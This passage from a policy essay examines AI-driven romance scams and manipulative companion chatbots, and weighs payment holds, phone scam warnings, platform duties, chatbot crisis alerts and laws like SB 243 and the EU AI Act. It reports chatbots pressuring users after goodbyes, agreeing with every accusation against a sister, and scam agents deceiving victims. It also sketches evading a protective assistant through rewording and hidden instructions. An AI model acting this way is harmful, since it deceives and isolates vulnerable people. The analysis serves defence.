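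The break with his sister does include a distinct act, when he blocks her number one night. His phone could delay the block for a day and suggest that he talk to a friend first. But people also block numbers to get away from stalkers and violent former partners. The phone has no good way to tell their cases from his, and a day's delay could put them in danger.

The third premise has a similar problem. A thief has to get money out of the victim's account, so he usually needs a bank, a card network or a cryptocurrency exchange. The man's nightly conversations involve only his phone, his internet provider and the chatbot company. The internet provider carries encrypted traffic that it can't read. The chatbot company can read the conversations, but its own product is doing the harm.

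Even when the aim is to prevent financial fraud, anyone who interrupts conversations will face the same base-rate problem as banks, because most people who start talking to a stranger online are not talking to a criminal.

### One romance-baiting case and the firms it passes through

Take the 71-year-old surveyor whose broker held her $80,000, and suppose that the man she met online was an AI agent. It approached her on a dating app and after four days suggested an encrypted messaging app, for privacy. Scam workers do this with promising targets partly to escape the first platform's safeguards, as Gressel and colleagues found. For ten weeks it wrote to her every morning and evening, and sometimes called in a synthetic voice. Then it sent her to a trading site, where her first $500 seemed to grow and she could withdraw $100. Real withdrawals like this are a standard way to persuade victims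 to send more. Six kinds of firm had some part in the fraud:

| Firm | What it can see | What it could delay | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Both sides of the conversation | The agent's replies | It can't reach the victim, and criminals can run downloadable models themselves |
| Dating app | The profile and the first few days of messages | Early messages from a new profile | The conversation soon moves elsewhere |
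| Messaging app | Who contacts whom, and how often | First messages and calls from a stranger | Encryption hides what they say |
| Phone network | Ordinary calls and texts | A suspicious call or text | Internet calls look like any other data, and the law protects confidentiality |
| Phone operating system | Open apps, calls, screen sharing and, in principle, the text on the screen | Opening or installing an app | Users may not accept a phone that reads everything |
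| Bank or broker | The amount, the payee and past payments | The payment | It sees nothing of the conversation |

The AI company may be best placed to see the persuasion. Encryption doesn't hide the conversation from it, because the agent has to pass each of the surveyor's replies to the model to answer them. But the company's customer is the criminal, and it has no name or phone number for the surveyor. It can suspend the criminal's account, which would interrupt the manipulation until he opened another. It would also have to recognise the fraud, and the moderation filters that Gressel and colleagues tested failed to do so.

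Identity checks at the dating app would probably not have kept the agent out. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they set up profiles with bought identities, often for $70 to $100 each, a small sum compared with an $80,000 theft. The app could flag any message that contains a phone number, but most of these alerts would be false because genuine couples exchange numbers too. A better trigger is the removal of a profile for fraud. The app can then tell everyone who exchanged messages with that profile, as Vermont law already requires. The surveyor would be warned while she was still talking to the man elsewhere, and nobody would have to read her private messages.

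End-to-end encryption lets only the recipient's device unscramble a message, so the messaging company can see little more than patterns of contact. The company could still show a warning, or hold a first message for a few hours, when a new account writes to many strangers. A criminal could avoid this by having each account write to only a few people, but would then need many more accounts.

The surveyor's phone has to decrypt messages to display them, so software on the phone can read messages that the messaging company cannot. *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* says that Google has launched scam detection for phone calls, texts and the notifications that chat apps display. According to Android Authority, the version in Google's own messaging app runs on the phone and initially looked for scams such as fake package deliveries. A fake delivery notice is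 recognizable within a message or two, unlike an affectionate "good morning" from a man the surveyor has known for ten weeks.

Google's only comparative figure comes from a survey it commissioned, in which Android users were 58 per cent more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. The survey covered 5,100 smartphone users in the United States, Brazil and India. The two groups may differ in income, age and how widely their phone numbers have leaked, and respondents could report only the scam texts they recognised. The figure does not measure how many people lost money.

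Phone networks have acted on a much larger scale. The Home Office (2026) reported in November that British networks had blocked more than a billion scam calls and messages in a year, and O2 now uses AI to block 3 million calls a week. These figures count attempts, which cost fraudsters almost nothing to repeat. Over the same period, scams in which criminals call or message people while posing as a mobile provider rose by 85 per cent, to more than 15,000 cases in 2026, with losses of over £32 million. The rise might have been steeper without the blocking, but these figures don't show whether it would have been.

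Blocking is also a small ban, because the person called never gets to decide whether to take the call. It suits the fake security alert, which arrived as an ordinary text. In the surveyor's case, the network had almost nothing to block because the man's calls travelled as internet data.

### Thirty seconds before the bank app opens

Google's in-call protection is the phone measure closest to a circuit breaker. It starts when someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen and talking to a number not in their contacts. The phone shows a warning with a button that ends both the call and the screen sharing, and the user has to wait 30 seconds before carrying on. Google began a pilot in 2025 with the UK banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. It then extended the feature to most major UK banks, ran pilots in Brazil and India, and started one in the United States in December 2025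 with firms including JPMorganChase and Cash App.

The trigger is well chosen. Few people have an honest reason to show their banking to a stranger on the phone, so false alarms should be rare, and a grandson who is helping with the app will normally be in the contacts. A false alarm also causes a delay of only half a minute. A pause has to separate the target from the manipulator, but here the target must do this herself by pressing the button. If she doesn't, the caller has 30 seconds to explain the warning away.

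Google says the British pilot helped thousands of users end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It doesn't say how many people saw the warning and carried on, how many rang the caller back, or how many would have hung up anyway. The company could find out by randomly assigning phones to have no pause, a 30-second pause or a two-minute pause, and asking the banks how many customers in each group later reported fraud.

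A trigger this narrow will miss many cases. The woman with the fake security alert never shared her screen, so the phone would have let her open her bank's app as usual. The surveyor saved the man's number months ago, so the phone would not treat him as a stranger. A fraudster who knows the rule can ask his target to save his number first, which takes a few seconds. Google could partly prevent this by treating any contact added in the past week as a stranger.

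Android also intervenes before some actions that can enable theft. During a call with an unknown number, it blocks or warns about attempts to switch off the phone's malware scanner, install an app from outside the official store or give an app special permissions, according to PhoneArena's *Android rolls out several in-call protections to stop scammers in their tracks*. An honest user can nearly always do these things after hanging up, so even a complete block during the call would cause very little inconvenience. Such a block would help less against fake trading sites, because a victim who can't install the app can use the website. An insider told Gressel and colleagues that a replica site with laptop, tablet and mobile versions costs a little over $200.

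### Duties on platforms and networks

Most of these measures are voluntary, and the platform where a scam begins loses nothing when a bank's customer pays the scammer. Australia and the European Union are trying to change this.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The Australian Treasury (2026) announced on 28 May that the government had designated these as the first sectors. ASIC, which will supervise the banks, says in *Scams Prevention Framework* that firms had to join a free complaints service by 1 September 2026. Most of their duties begin on 31 March 2027, it says, with more expected by the end of that year. Penalties reach A$50 million per breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

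The Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2026) to the draft codes sets out a trigger and a rule for release, much like those of a payment hold. The trigger is "actionable scam intelligence", which a firm has once it has reasonable grounds to suspect that an activity on its service is a scam. The draft codes would require banks and platforms to assess the risks of disruptive action and to reverse it if the activity turns out not to be a scam. Telecoms companies are exempt from both duties, so a business whose number a network blocks by mistake would have less protection than one whose account a platform suspends.

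The framework would leave a gap at the start of the surveyor's case. Among digital platforms, it covers instant messaging, social media and search advertising. The November 2025 proposals left out dating apps, according to GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework*, an analysis by an international anti-scam alliance, and the draft codes of May 2026 do not list them either. The definition of a scam also requires deception, so it would not cover a companion app that keeps a user talking by making him feel guilty.

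Twelve consumer organisations called the proposals "weak and confusing" in the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026). Under one proposal, victims who lost less than A$3,000 would get an automatic refund without a full investigation. That would help many people who bought from a fake shop, but few victims of romance-baiting lose so little.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is further from taking effect. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The rules would apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026), so not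 before autumn 2028.

Under the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, a bank must refund a consumer who was manipulated by a fraudster posing as that bank and using the bank's own channels, such as its phone number or email address. The consumer must report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and loses the refund if she was grossly negligent. The woman with the fake security alert could probably have claimed a refund if she had lived in the EU, but the surveyor could not have, because the man in that case posed as a suitor rather than as the bank.

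The text extends duties to other firms too:

- Phone and messaging companies must take measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud on their services, including faked caller numbers.
- The largest platforms and search engines must refuse advertisements for regulated financial services until the advertiser supplies evidence of authorisation.
- A platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up must compensate a bank for refunds that result from it.

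The advertising rule works like a pause on the advertiser, not the target, with a clear release condition. The compensation rule gives platforms a financial reason to act, but a weaker one than the British refund duty gave banks. A platform becomes liable only once it is aware of the content, and it has no general duty to look for it. The bank can also recover from the platform only what it has refunded to the customer. Since the bank owes the surveyor no refund for a payment she authorised to a romance scammer, it has nothing to recover from the platform where she met him.

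Privacy is another limit. Under the text, measures against impersonation should not involve "generalised and indiscriminate monitoring" of what people write or of all their traffic data. Banks, platforms and communications companies may exchange data when they have objective grounds to suspect that a user is committing fraud. These exchanges could help a bank recognise a criminal's account, but the rule does not let a messaging company tell banks which of its customers are lonely.

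European banks have little room to pause instant payments themselves. The money must arrive within ten seconds, so the rule that a bank must contact the customer when it suspends a suspicious payment does not apply to these payments. The bank must pay or refuse based on the evidence already in its systems.

The only measured result for rules on platforms comes from Singapore. Police there credit measures introduced in June 2024 with helping to reduce scam cases on the designated platforms by about 37 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to otp.sg's *Singapore tightens rules on social media advertisers and messaging platforms* (2026). The rules probably account for only part of the drop, because scammers may have moved to platforms the rules don't cover and Singapore introduced several other anti-scam measures in 2025. In August 2026 the police issued new codes that cover services such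 as Facebook, TikTok, WhatsApp and Telegram, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore tightens scam rules for social media, messaging and eCommerce platforms* (2026). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has proposed stricter checks on advertisers and would expect technology firms to test their AI tools for weaknesses that criminals could exploit, according to Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*.

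### Waiting periods for other acts

The EU text also contains a well-designed delay on raising spending limits, rather than on payments themselves. Customers will be able to set their own limits, and an increase made through an app or by phone will take effect after four hours by default. They can shorten the delay or switch it off, but The Portugal Brief points out that this change also has to wait. A fraudster therefore can't get round the delay by telling the victim to turn it off first, as they could with India's proposed one-hour lag. The woman who lost $18,000 raised her daily limit during a 70-minute scam call, which a four-hour delay would have outlasted.

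A waiting period suits acts that someone other than the customer has to process, that are rarely urgent and that are hard to reverse. A power of attorney fits these conditions well, because whoever holds one may be able to empty the customer's accounts within days. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney has no effect until a public office registers it. Registration includes a four-week wait that works as a circuit breaker with outside contact, because people the signer named in advance can object during it. In the United States, a power of attorney often takes effect on signing, but a bank could still pause the first large withdrawal made with it.

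Loans against a home are another good place for a pause, since fraudsters often push victims to borrow once their savings are gone. US law already lets borrowers cancel many such loans within three business days, and the lender can't pay out the money until that period ends. The rule guards against hasty borrowing in general, so lenders can apply it without suspecting fraud or insulting the borrower.

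A change of beneficiary on a pension or life insurance policy is less suitable for a pause. The insurer has to process the change, but the customer can usually reverse it at any time before she dies, so if she was manipulated she already has time to reconsider. If she died during a waiting period, the money would go to someone she had chosen to remove. The insurer could instead accept the change at once and write to her a month later to ask whether it still reflects her wishes, with a copy to her trusted contact if she has agreed.

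Wills are the hardest case because someone can write one at home with a chatbot's help and sign it in front of two neighbours, and no firm or public office has to know about it until the person dies. A compulsory wait would also defeat the last wishes of anyone who died before it ended. A lawyer who meets the client alone can ask who suggested the new will, but this only helps people who go to a lawyer.

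### An assistant that the user chooses

An AI assistant could read a user's conversations as they happen, rather than wait for a distinct act such as a payment, and tell her when they begin to look like manipulation. It could remind the surveyor that the man has cancelled four meetings, and that a friend who said in March that he would never discuss money is now recommending a trading site. She would have chosen the assistant herself beforehand, while calm, much as she might have named a trusted contact.

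The assistant's alerts would also be right more often than a bank's. Suppose that 100 new people write to the surveyor in a year and one is a fraudster. An assistant that recognises 80 per cent of fraudsters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would give her about three alerts a year. More than a quarter of them would be right, compared with only 4 per cent of the bank's flags in the earlier illustration. But these rates are assumptions, and 80 per cent is optimistic for romance-baiting, given how badly the existing filters did.

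Google's scam detection is the closest thing to such an assistant in wide use, and there seems to be no published trial of whether any assistant of this kind prevents losses. Researchers could run one by repeating the fake government scam that Yu and colleagues staged in Chicago, with the assistant on the phones of a random half of the participants. In the original study, 16.4 per cent of people went along with the scam. If the assistant halved that share, a sample about as large as the original 644 people would probably be enough to detect the difference. Testing an assistant against romance-baiting would take weeks of conversation, and the researchers would have to befriend people under false pretences.

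Criminals can install an assistant that runs on the phone too, so their AI agent could test each message on its own copy and reword it until no alert appeared. The agent could also hide instructions to the assistant in a photo or a link. The assistant would do better to judge things that rewording can't change, such as whether the sender has ever met the user or anybody the user knows.

The fraudster could also tell her to switch it off. One answer, modeled on the EU's rule on spending limits, is to let her do so at any time but delay the change by a day. She could also allow the assistant to message her sister in the meantime. Without some power of this kind, the assistant can only warn her, and a warning is easy to dismiss after ten weeks of affection.

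If the assistant's maker also sells a companion app, it has little reason to tell users that they spend too long on the app. Even an independent assistant might become less useful if it behaved like the chatbot that asked distressed users fewer questions as the weeks passed. The assistant would also read messages from the surveyor's real friends, who never agreed to that. Processing the messages on the phone and keeping no copy would reduce the intrusion but not remove it.

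When persuasion changes someone's beliefs, an assistant may be the only outside check available, but it would have less evidence to work with. It could point out to the man who blocked his sister that his chatbot has agreed with every accusation he has made in the past month, and suggest that he ask another relative what happened, though it could not tell him whether the accusations are true.

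## Pauses and alerts inside chatbots and companion apps

The company that runs a chatbot can already read what a user types into it, whereas a separate assistant can warn her about a manipulative conversation only after she installs it. Some companies use this access to alert someone outside the conversation when a user seems to be in danger. So far the alerts cover suicide and self-harm, not fraud or manipulation.

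### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Suppose a divorced man of 45 wants his brother to know if he is ever in crisis. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature for this, which OpenAI has offered to adult users since 7 May 2026. The man names his brother in the settings, and ChatGPT sends the brother an invitation that explains the role. The brother has a week to accept, and the feature stays off until he does. If he declines, the man can name another adult.

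Some months later, the man writes something that OpenAI's automated systems classify as a serious concern. ChatGPT tells him that it may notify his brother and suggests ways he could start the conversation himself. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the brother gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, with a link to advice on how to talk about it but no quotes from the chat. The man can remove his brother at any time, and the brother can withdraw.

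OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds that staff will not review a conversation for this purpose unless the user has already received the warning. The feature works only on personal accounts, so no alert goes out when someone confides in ChatGPT on a work or university account. The help page refers only to suicide, while the launch announcement refers to self-harm, so it isn't clear whether the feature covers people who hurt themselves without wanting to die.

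The feature shares its name with the brokers' version but little of its design:

| | Brokers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the subject | The firm must make a reasonable effort to ask | Usually the user, who has to find the setting |
| Does the contact have to agree? | No | Yes, within a week |
| Grounds for an alert | Suspected exploitation, or questions about health, address or legal representatives | A serious concern about suicide or self-harm |
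| Notice to the customer | Within two business days of a hold | Before staff review the conversation |
| What the contact may learn | Details of the account and the payment | Only the general reason |
| What the firm can stop | A payment, for up to 55 business days | Nothing |

OpenAI's version is better in one respect, because the contact has already agreed to the role and knows roughly what a message from ChatGPT would mean. A customer's contact may first learn of the role when the broker calls. Brokers could also get the contact's agreement in advance without any change in the rules.

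The alert provides outside contact but no pause, so it is only half of a circuit breaker. The man can keep typing while staff review his case and after his brother gets the alert. That is probably right when the risk is suicide, because cutting off the conversation could leave him with nobody to talk to at two in the morning. In a feature meant to stop fraud, the lack of a pause would be a serious gap.

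A version of Trusted Contact for fraud could still be useful. The surveyor whose broker is holding her $80,000 might ask ChatGPT to help her write a complaint and paste in several of her suitor's messages to explain the urgency. ChatGPT would then have evidence that her broker lacks, and OpenAI would be a true third party because it has no stake in the theft. But Trusted Contact would not alert her sister, since nobody has mentioned suicide.

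To extend the feature to fraud, OpenAI would have to change two of its rules. The surveyor can remove her sister at any time, and a fraudster could tell her to do so, so removals would need a waiting period. The advance warning would also have to change, because the surveyor might forward it to the fraudster. If the reviewers meet their target, he would then have up to an hour to prepare her for her sister's call.

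### Few users seem to know about it

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of its Trusted Contact feature but gave no numbers. If 2 per cent of those million users had named a contact, the feature could reach at most about 20,000 of them, even with perfect detection.

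Neither NPR's reporter nor her editor had come across the feature while using ChatGPT, and a colleague who opened a new account was not told about it. When the colleague asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature does not work in voice mode, though OpenAI says it is working on that. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest naming a contact once it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

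Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. In focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's nudge would persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because many of them believe they are a burden to others.

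OpenAI could ask everyone who opens an account to name a contact, as brokers must try to do. Some people would later forget about the contact they named, but ChatGPT could remind them once a year.

### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of alerts for parents, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 after a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had taken his own life. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the parents accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing his suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI disputes. Families have since brought similar cases about adults. In one, a father alleges that Google's Gemini drew his son into a delusional relationship and contributed to the son's suicide.

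Other companies have so far concentrated on teenagers. In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents in four countries when a teenager's chats with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, provided the family uses Instagram's supervision tools. As at OpenAI, a person reviews each case before the alert goes out. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reports that Meta will "err on the side of caution" when the teenager's intent is unclear. That will mean more false alarms and fewer missed cases. Meta is also building a way to contact the emergency services. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google appears to be developing similar alerts for Gemini.

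A California law signed on 10 September 2026 requires chatbot companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and sets time limits for minors, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The bill gave companies 12 hours to tell the parent, and only if the parent's and child's accounts were linked, according to an analysis written for the California Legislature in June, before the final vote. OpenAI's own target is one hour, so the law may matter more for companies that had no alerts.

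The time limits are closer to a circuit breaker than the alerts are. In the June version, the limits applied by default and only a parent could change them, so someone outside the conversation decided when the child could continue. No law gives an adult's relatives that power, and few adults would want such a law.

### Break reminders and crisis protocols

For adults, US states have mostly chosen reminders. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, was one of the first such laws. It covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots, work tools and most video game characters. The exemptions do not name general assistants such as ChatGPT, so whether the law covers one depends on how far it can sustain a relationship.

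A company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a protocol for suicidal users of any age that includes referring them to a crisis line, and it must publish the details. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The reminder must appear "by default", which suggests that a teenager could turn it off.

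New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires reminders for adults too. Other states have since passed similar laws, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often each requires a reminder:

| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
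| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

All these states also require a crisis protocol. Georgia and Washington require it to cover eating disorders as well, and Connecticut and Rhode Island require it to cover threats against other people. Many of the laws are too new to have produced results. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and Nebraska's and Idaho's take effect that July, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

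Enforcement also differs by state. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon also allows private claims, at $1,000 each. A user would find it hard to show that a missing break reminder injured him, but a family would have a much stronger case if their son told a companion app that he wanted to die and it didn't refer him to a crisis line.

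A reminder adds friction but is not a circuit breaker, because it imposes no wait and involves no one else. The man who turned against his sister now spends four hours a night with his chatbot. If he uses a companion app in New York, the app reminds him after three hours that he is talking to a machine, which he already knows. In California, he gets no break reminder because he is an adult. A user who chats for 20 minutes six times a day may never reach the three-hour mark.

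It is unclear whether these reminders change what people do. Many customers click through fraud warnings when making payments, and chatbot users may ignore reminders too. Reminders could even backfire. One may prompt the user to say goodbye, and most of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested often answered a goodbye with emotional pressure. The chatbot could then talk the user out of the break, even though the company had complied with the reminder rule. Regularly telling a lonely person that his only companion isn't real might also make him lonelier, without giving him anyone else to talk to.

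A companion app company could test the effects of reminders and breaks by randomly giving users no reminder, a reminder, or a ten-minute break during which the chatbot doesn't reply. It would then compare how long each group used the app over the next month and how lonely they said they felt. Official figures won't show these effects. From July 2027 California will collect the number of crisis referrals each company makes, but a high number could mean that the company's users are in more distress or that it detects distress better. Nobody has to report what happened to users after the referral.

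### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American laws by prohibiting some manipulative systems. These bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

To show that a chatbot broke the ban on manipulation, an authority would have to prove that:

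1. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect was to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under this ban, the authority does not have to identify a manipulative technique, but it must still show that the system materially distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. Neither ban requires proof that the company intended the harm.

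The manipulation ban covers some cases that the payment rules miss, such as a chatbot that uses a widower's guilt about his late wife to get him to move his savings, without telling him anything false. If he lost most of his money in a bad fund, the harm would be clear, and the authority would mainly have to prove that he wouldn't have chosen the fund without the pressure.

Less dramatic cases would probably fail. A companion app that uses guilt to keep someone typing for another minute has manipulated him, but a lost minute is not significant harm. The man who broke with his sister has suffered real harm, but his chatbot mostly agreed with him. It would be difficult to prove that agreement was a "purposefully manipulative" technique, or that he would otherwise have stayed on good terms with her. Grief and loneliness also do not fit easily under the ban on exploiting vulnerability, because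 the Act's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

It is unclear whether any authority has enforced either ban. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025, but it did so under privacy law. It did not have to prove that Replika had changed anyone's decisions, which may be one reason why privacy law led to a penalty sooner.

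### Why manipulation is harder to detect than a suspicious payment

A bank screening for fraud has a specific event to judge, an amount at risk and, often, a later report from the customer that shows whether the bank was right. A chatbot company looking for manipulation usually has none of these. The influence is spread over hundreds of messages. The user may lose time, a friendship or a grip on reality, and people disagree about whether some of these are losses. For example, a man who leaves his wife after months of talking to a chatbot might be a victim of manipulation or might have made a good decision.

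The company also rarely finds out when it was wrong. Unlike a fraud victim who discovers that her money is gone, someone with a distorted belief doesn't recognise the problem. User ratings can mislead too, since Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs more favourably than average. Training a detector on those ratings would teach it to miss such conversations.

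Suicide risk is easier to detect than manipulation, which probably explains why the first alerts cover it. People at risk often say so, nearly everyone agrees that their death would be a loss, and clinicians have methods for assessing the danger. California requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but no comparable standard exists for manipulation.

Filters that judge each message separately do badly at detecting romance-baiting. Early grooming consists of kindness, interest and good-morning messages, which a friend would also send. Gressel and colleagues tested filters on artificial conversations that ran for seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and counted a whole conversation as flagged if a filter found a single message suspicious. Each filter therefore had more than 200 chances to flag each conversation. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 per cent of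 the conversations, Meta's 2 per cent and Google's 1.6 per cent, all for reasons unrelated to the fraud. The OpenAI and Google filters, which look mainly for abusive language, also missed every artificial tax scam.

The researchers propose software that tracks a whole conversation for patterns, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. This makes sense, and today's models can read a week of messages at once, which the filters in the test didn't do. But the AI company may never see the talk of money, because Gressel and colleagues expect senior scammers to keep handling that step themselves, even if AI does the rest. The company would then see only an affectionate friendship that stops. Its detector would have to flag the intimacy alone, and because nearly all close online friendships are genuine, most of its alerts would be false.

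When the chatbot itself is manipulating users, the difficulty is more commercial than technical. Detection should be easier because the company has both sides of the conversation from the first day. It could count how often its chatbot pleads with users to stay, or notice that a user has gone from half an hour a day to five hours.

### When the company is asked to interrupt its own product

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions and purchases by people who keep coming back, and advertising gives companies that run general chatbots a similar reason to want long sessions. A law requiring these companies to interrupt their users would cost them some income. A company is also not a third party when its own chatbot is pressing the user to stay.

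The July 2025 version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the service more, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. It would also have required break reminders every three hours for all users. The final law dropped the duty on rewards and engagement and limited the reminders to minors. The remaining requirement costs companies little because users can dismiss a reminder in a second.

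The conflict is weaker for suicide. A death can bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, so a company has its own reasons to prevent one, and it doesn't lose a customer by sending a short message to a brother. Lecher reports that OpenAI also supported the new California law on minors. If only one company limits sessions, it may lose users to less scrupulous competitors. It would lose far fewer if the law required every company to limit them, which is a good argument for legal limits even where companies are willing to act.

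#### Audits and independent reviewers

According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), California's new law requires companies to undergo an independent audit, but the audit reports stay confidential, and the attorney general will publish only an annual summary of them, starting in 2028. Parents choosing an app for a 14-year-old may not learn how it did in its audit. The summary could still help if it named companies.

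In November 2026, OpenAI described a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules on conflicts of interest, publication and cooling-off periods. The pilot covers whether models and safeguards behave as intended, but not whether the product keeps lonely people talking. Assessors with that much access could examine this too, for instance by checking whether a model change that lengthened sessions also made users more isolated.

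Independent staff could also replace the company's own reviewers. At OpenAI and Meta, the company decides which conversations to flag, and a person then decides whether to send the alert. If that person worked for a crisis charity, the company would no longer make the final decision. But the charity would still see only the conversations that the company's software flagged, so an independent reviewer could prevent false alarms more easily than missed cases. Another organisation would also read some of the most private things people write.

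#### Access for researchers

Outside researchers have had to rely on data that users donate or companies choose to study. Moore and colleagues used data from people who had reported harm, and Anthropic's own staff helped count the Claude conversations. Outsiders still can't measure how often other companies' companion apps harm their users. Regulators could require large services to give vetted researchers a random sample of conversations with the names removed, but people describe their lives to chatbots in such detail that removing names may not hide who they are. It would be safer to let researchers run their analysis on the company's servers and take away only the totals.

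#### Legal duties

The British refund duty is the best evidence that liability makes firms intervene, but copying it directly would not work for conversations, because a refund requires agreement on what was lost. Laws could instead prohibit conduct that outsiders can observe. Washington will do this for minors by banning techniques such as asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

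A ban on emotional pressure after a goodbye would be easy to check for users of any age, because De Freitas and colleagues ran their test without help from the companies. A regulator could repeat it every month and publish each company's results by name, without reading anyone's private messages or proving that a particular user came to harm. This remedy depends less on the company's goodwill than the others do. It would miss subtler influence, including the steady agreement that makes up much of the problem in the Claude data, so audits from inside the companies would still be useful.

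### Models that no provider can pause

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When a person runs one on their own computer, no company reads the conversation, so nobody can send an alert, insist on a break or suspend the account. A developer could train the model to suggest breaks or refer people to a crisis line, but a user with some skill can train that behaviour out.

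SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California, whichever model it runs on. A start-up that builds a companion app on a downloaded open-weight model therefore has the same duties as OpenAI would have for its own companion. The law leaves a gap for private copies, which have no operator other than the user.

The gap may be small in practice for companion users, because most will keep using an app that works straight away rather than set up their own. It matters more for crime. Gressel and colleagues focused on commercial services because these offer the most powerful models and scam workers already use them, but they note that criminals could switch to open models with the safeguards removed. The commercial models that won people's trust in the WhatsApp experiment were already outdated by late 2026, so downloadable models can probably now do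 the same.

Stricter checks at AI companies could therefore push criminals towards private models, much as checks on bank transfers may have pushed some fraud towards cryptocurrency. The checks would still make the fraud a little more expensive, since the gang would have to rent or buy its own computers and employ someone to run them. But the surveyor could not rely on these checks, because if her suitor ran on a private model, only the firms she used herself, such as her dating app, phone maker and broker, could interrupt him.

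## When a protective pause is paternalistic

The surveyor is an adult who wants to invest her own money, and she has not asked her broker, dating app or phone maker to protect her. If one of them stops her anyway, it needs a better reason than her choice looking unwise.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that an official may forcibly stop a man from crossing a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought.

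A bank is rarely certain that a payment will go to a thief, so Mill's rule would usually allow it to warn the customer but not to hold the money. The woman in Columbus who was shaking with fear of arrest probably fits his exception, but the surveyor, who has had three months to think, does not obviously fit.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that outsiders may interfere with a harmful choice if it is substantially involuntary, or briefly to find out whether it is. He called this soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* adapts Mill's example of a traveller about to cross a dangerous bridge. In its version, he speaks only Japanese, so nobody there can warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him for long enough to learn whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him go,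 whereas a hard paternalist might keep holding him for his own good.

Banks need permission to impose a pause while they investigate, because they nearly always act on suspicion. The permission also limits them, because it expires once they have an answer.

### The argument for a short pause

Applied to scams, soft paternalism supports an argument with four premises:

1. A choice that results from deception is not fully voluntary.
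2. An outsider can often tell when deception may be at work.
3. A short pause checks the choice without replacing it.
4. The harm that pauses avert outweighs the burden they impose.

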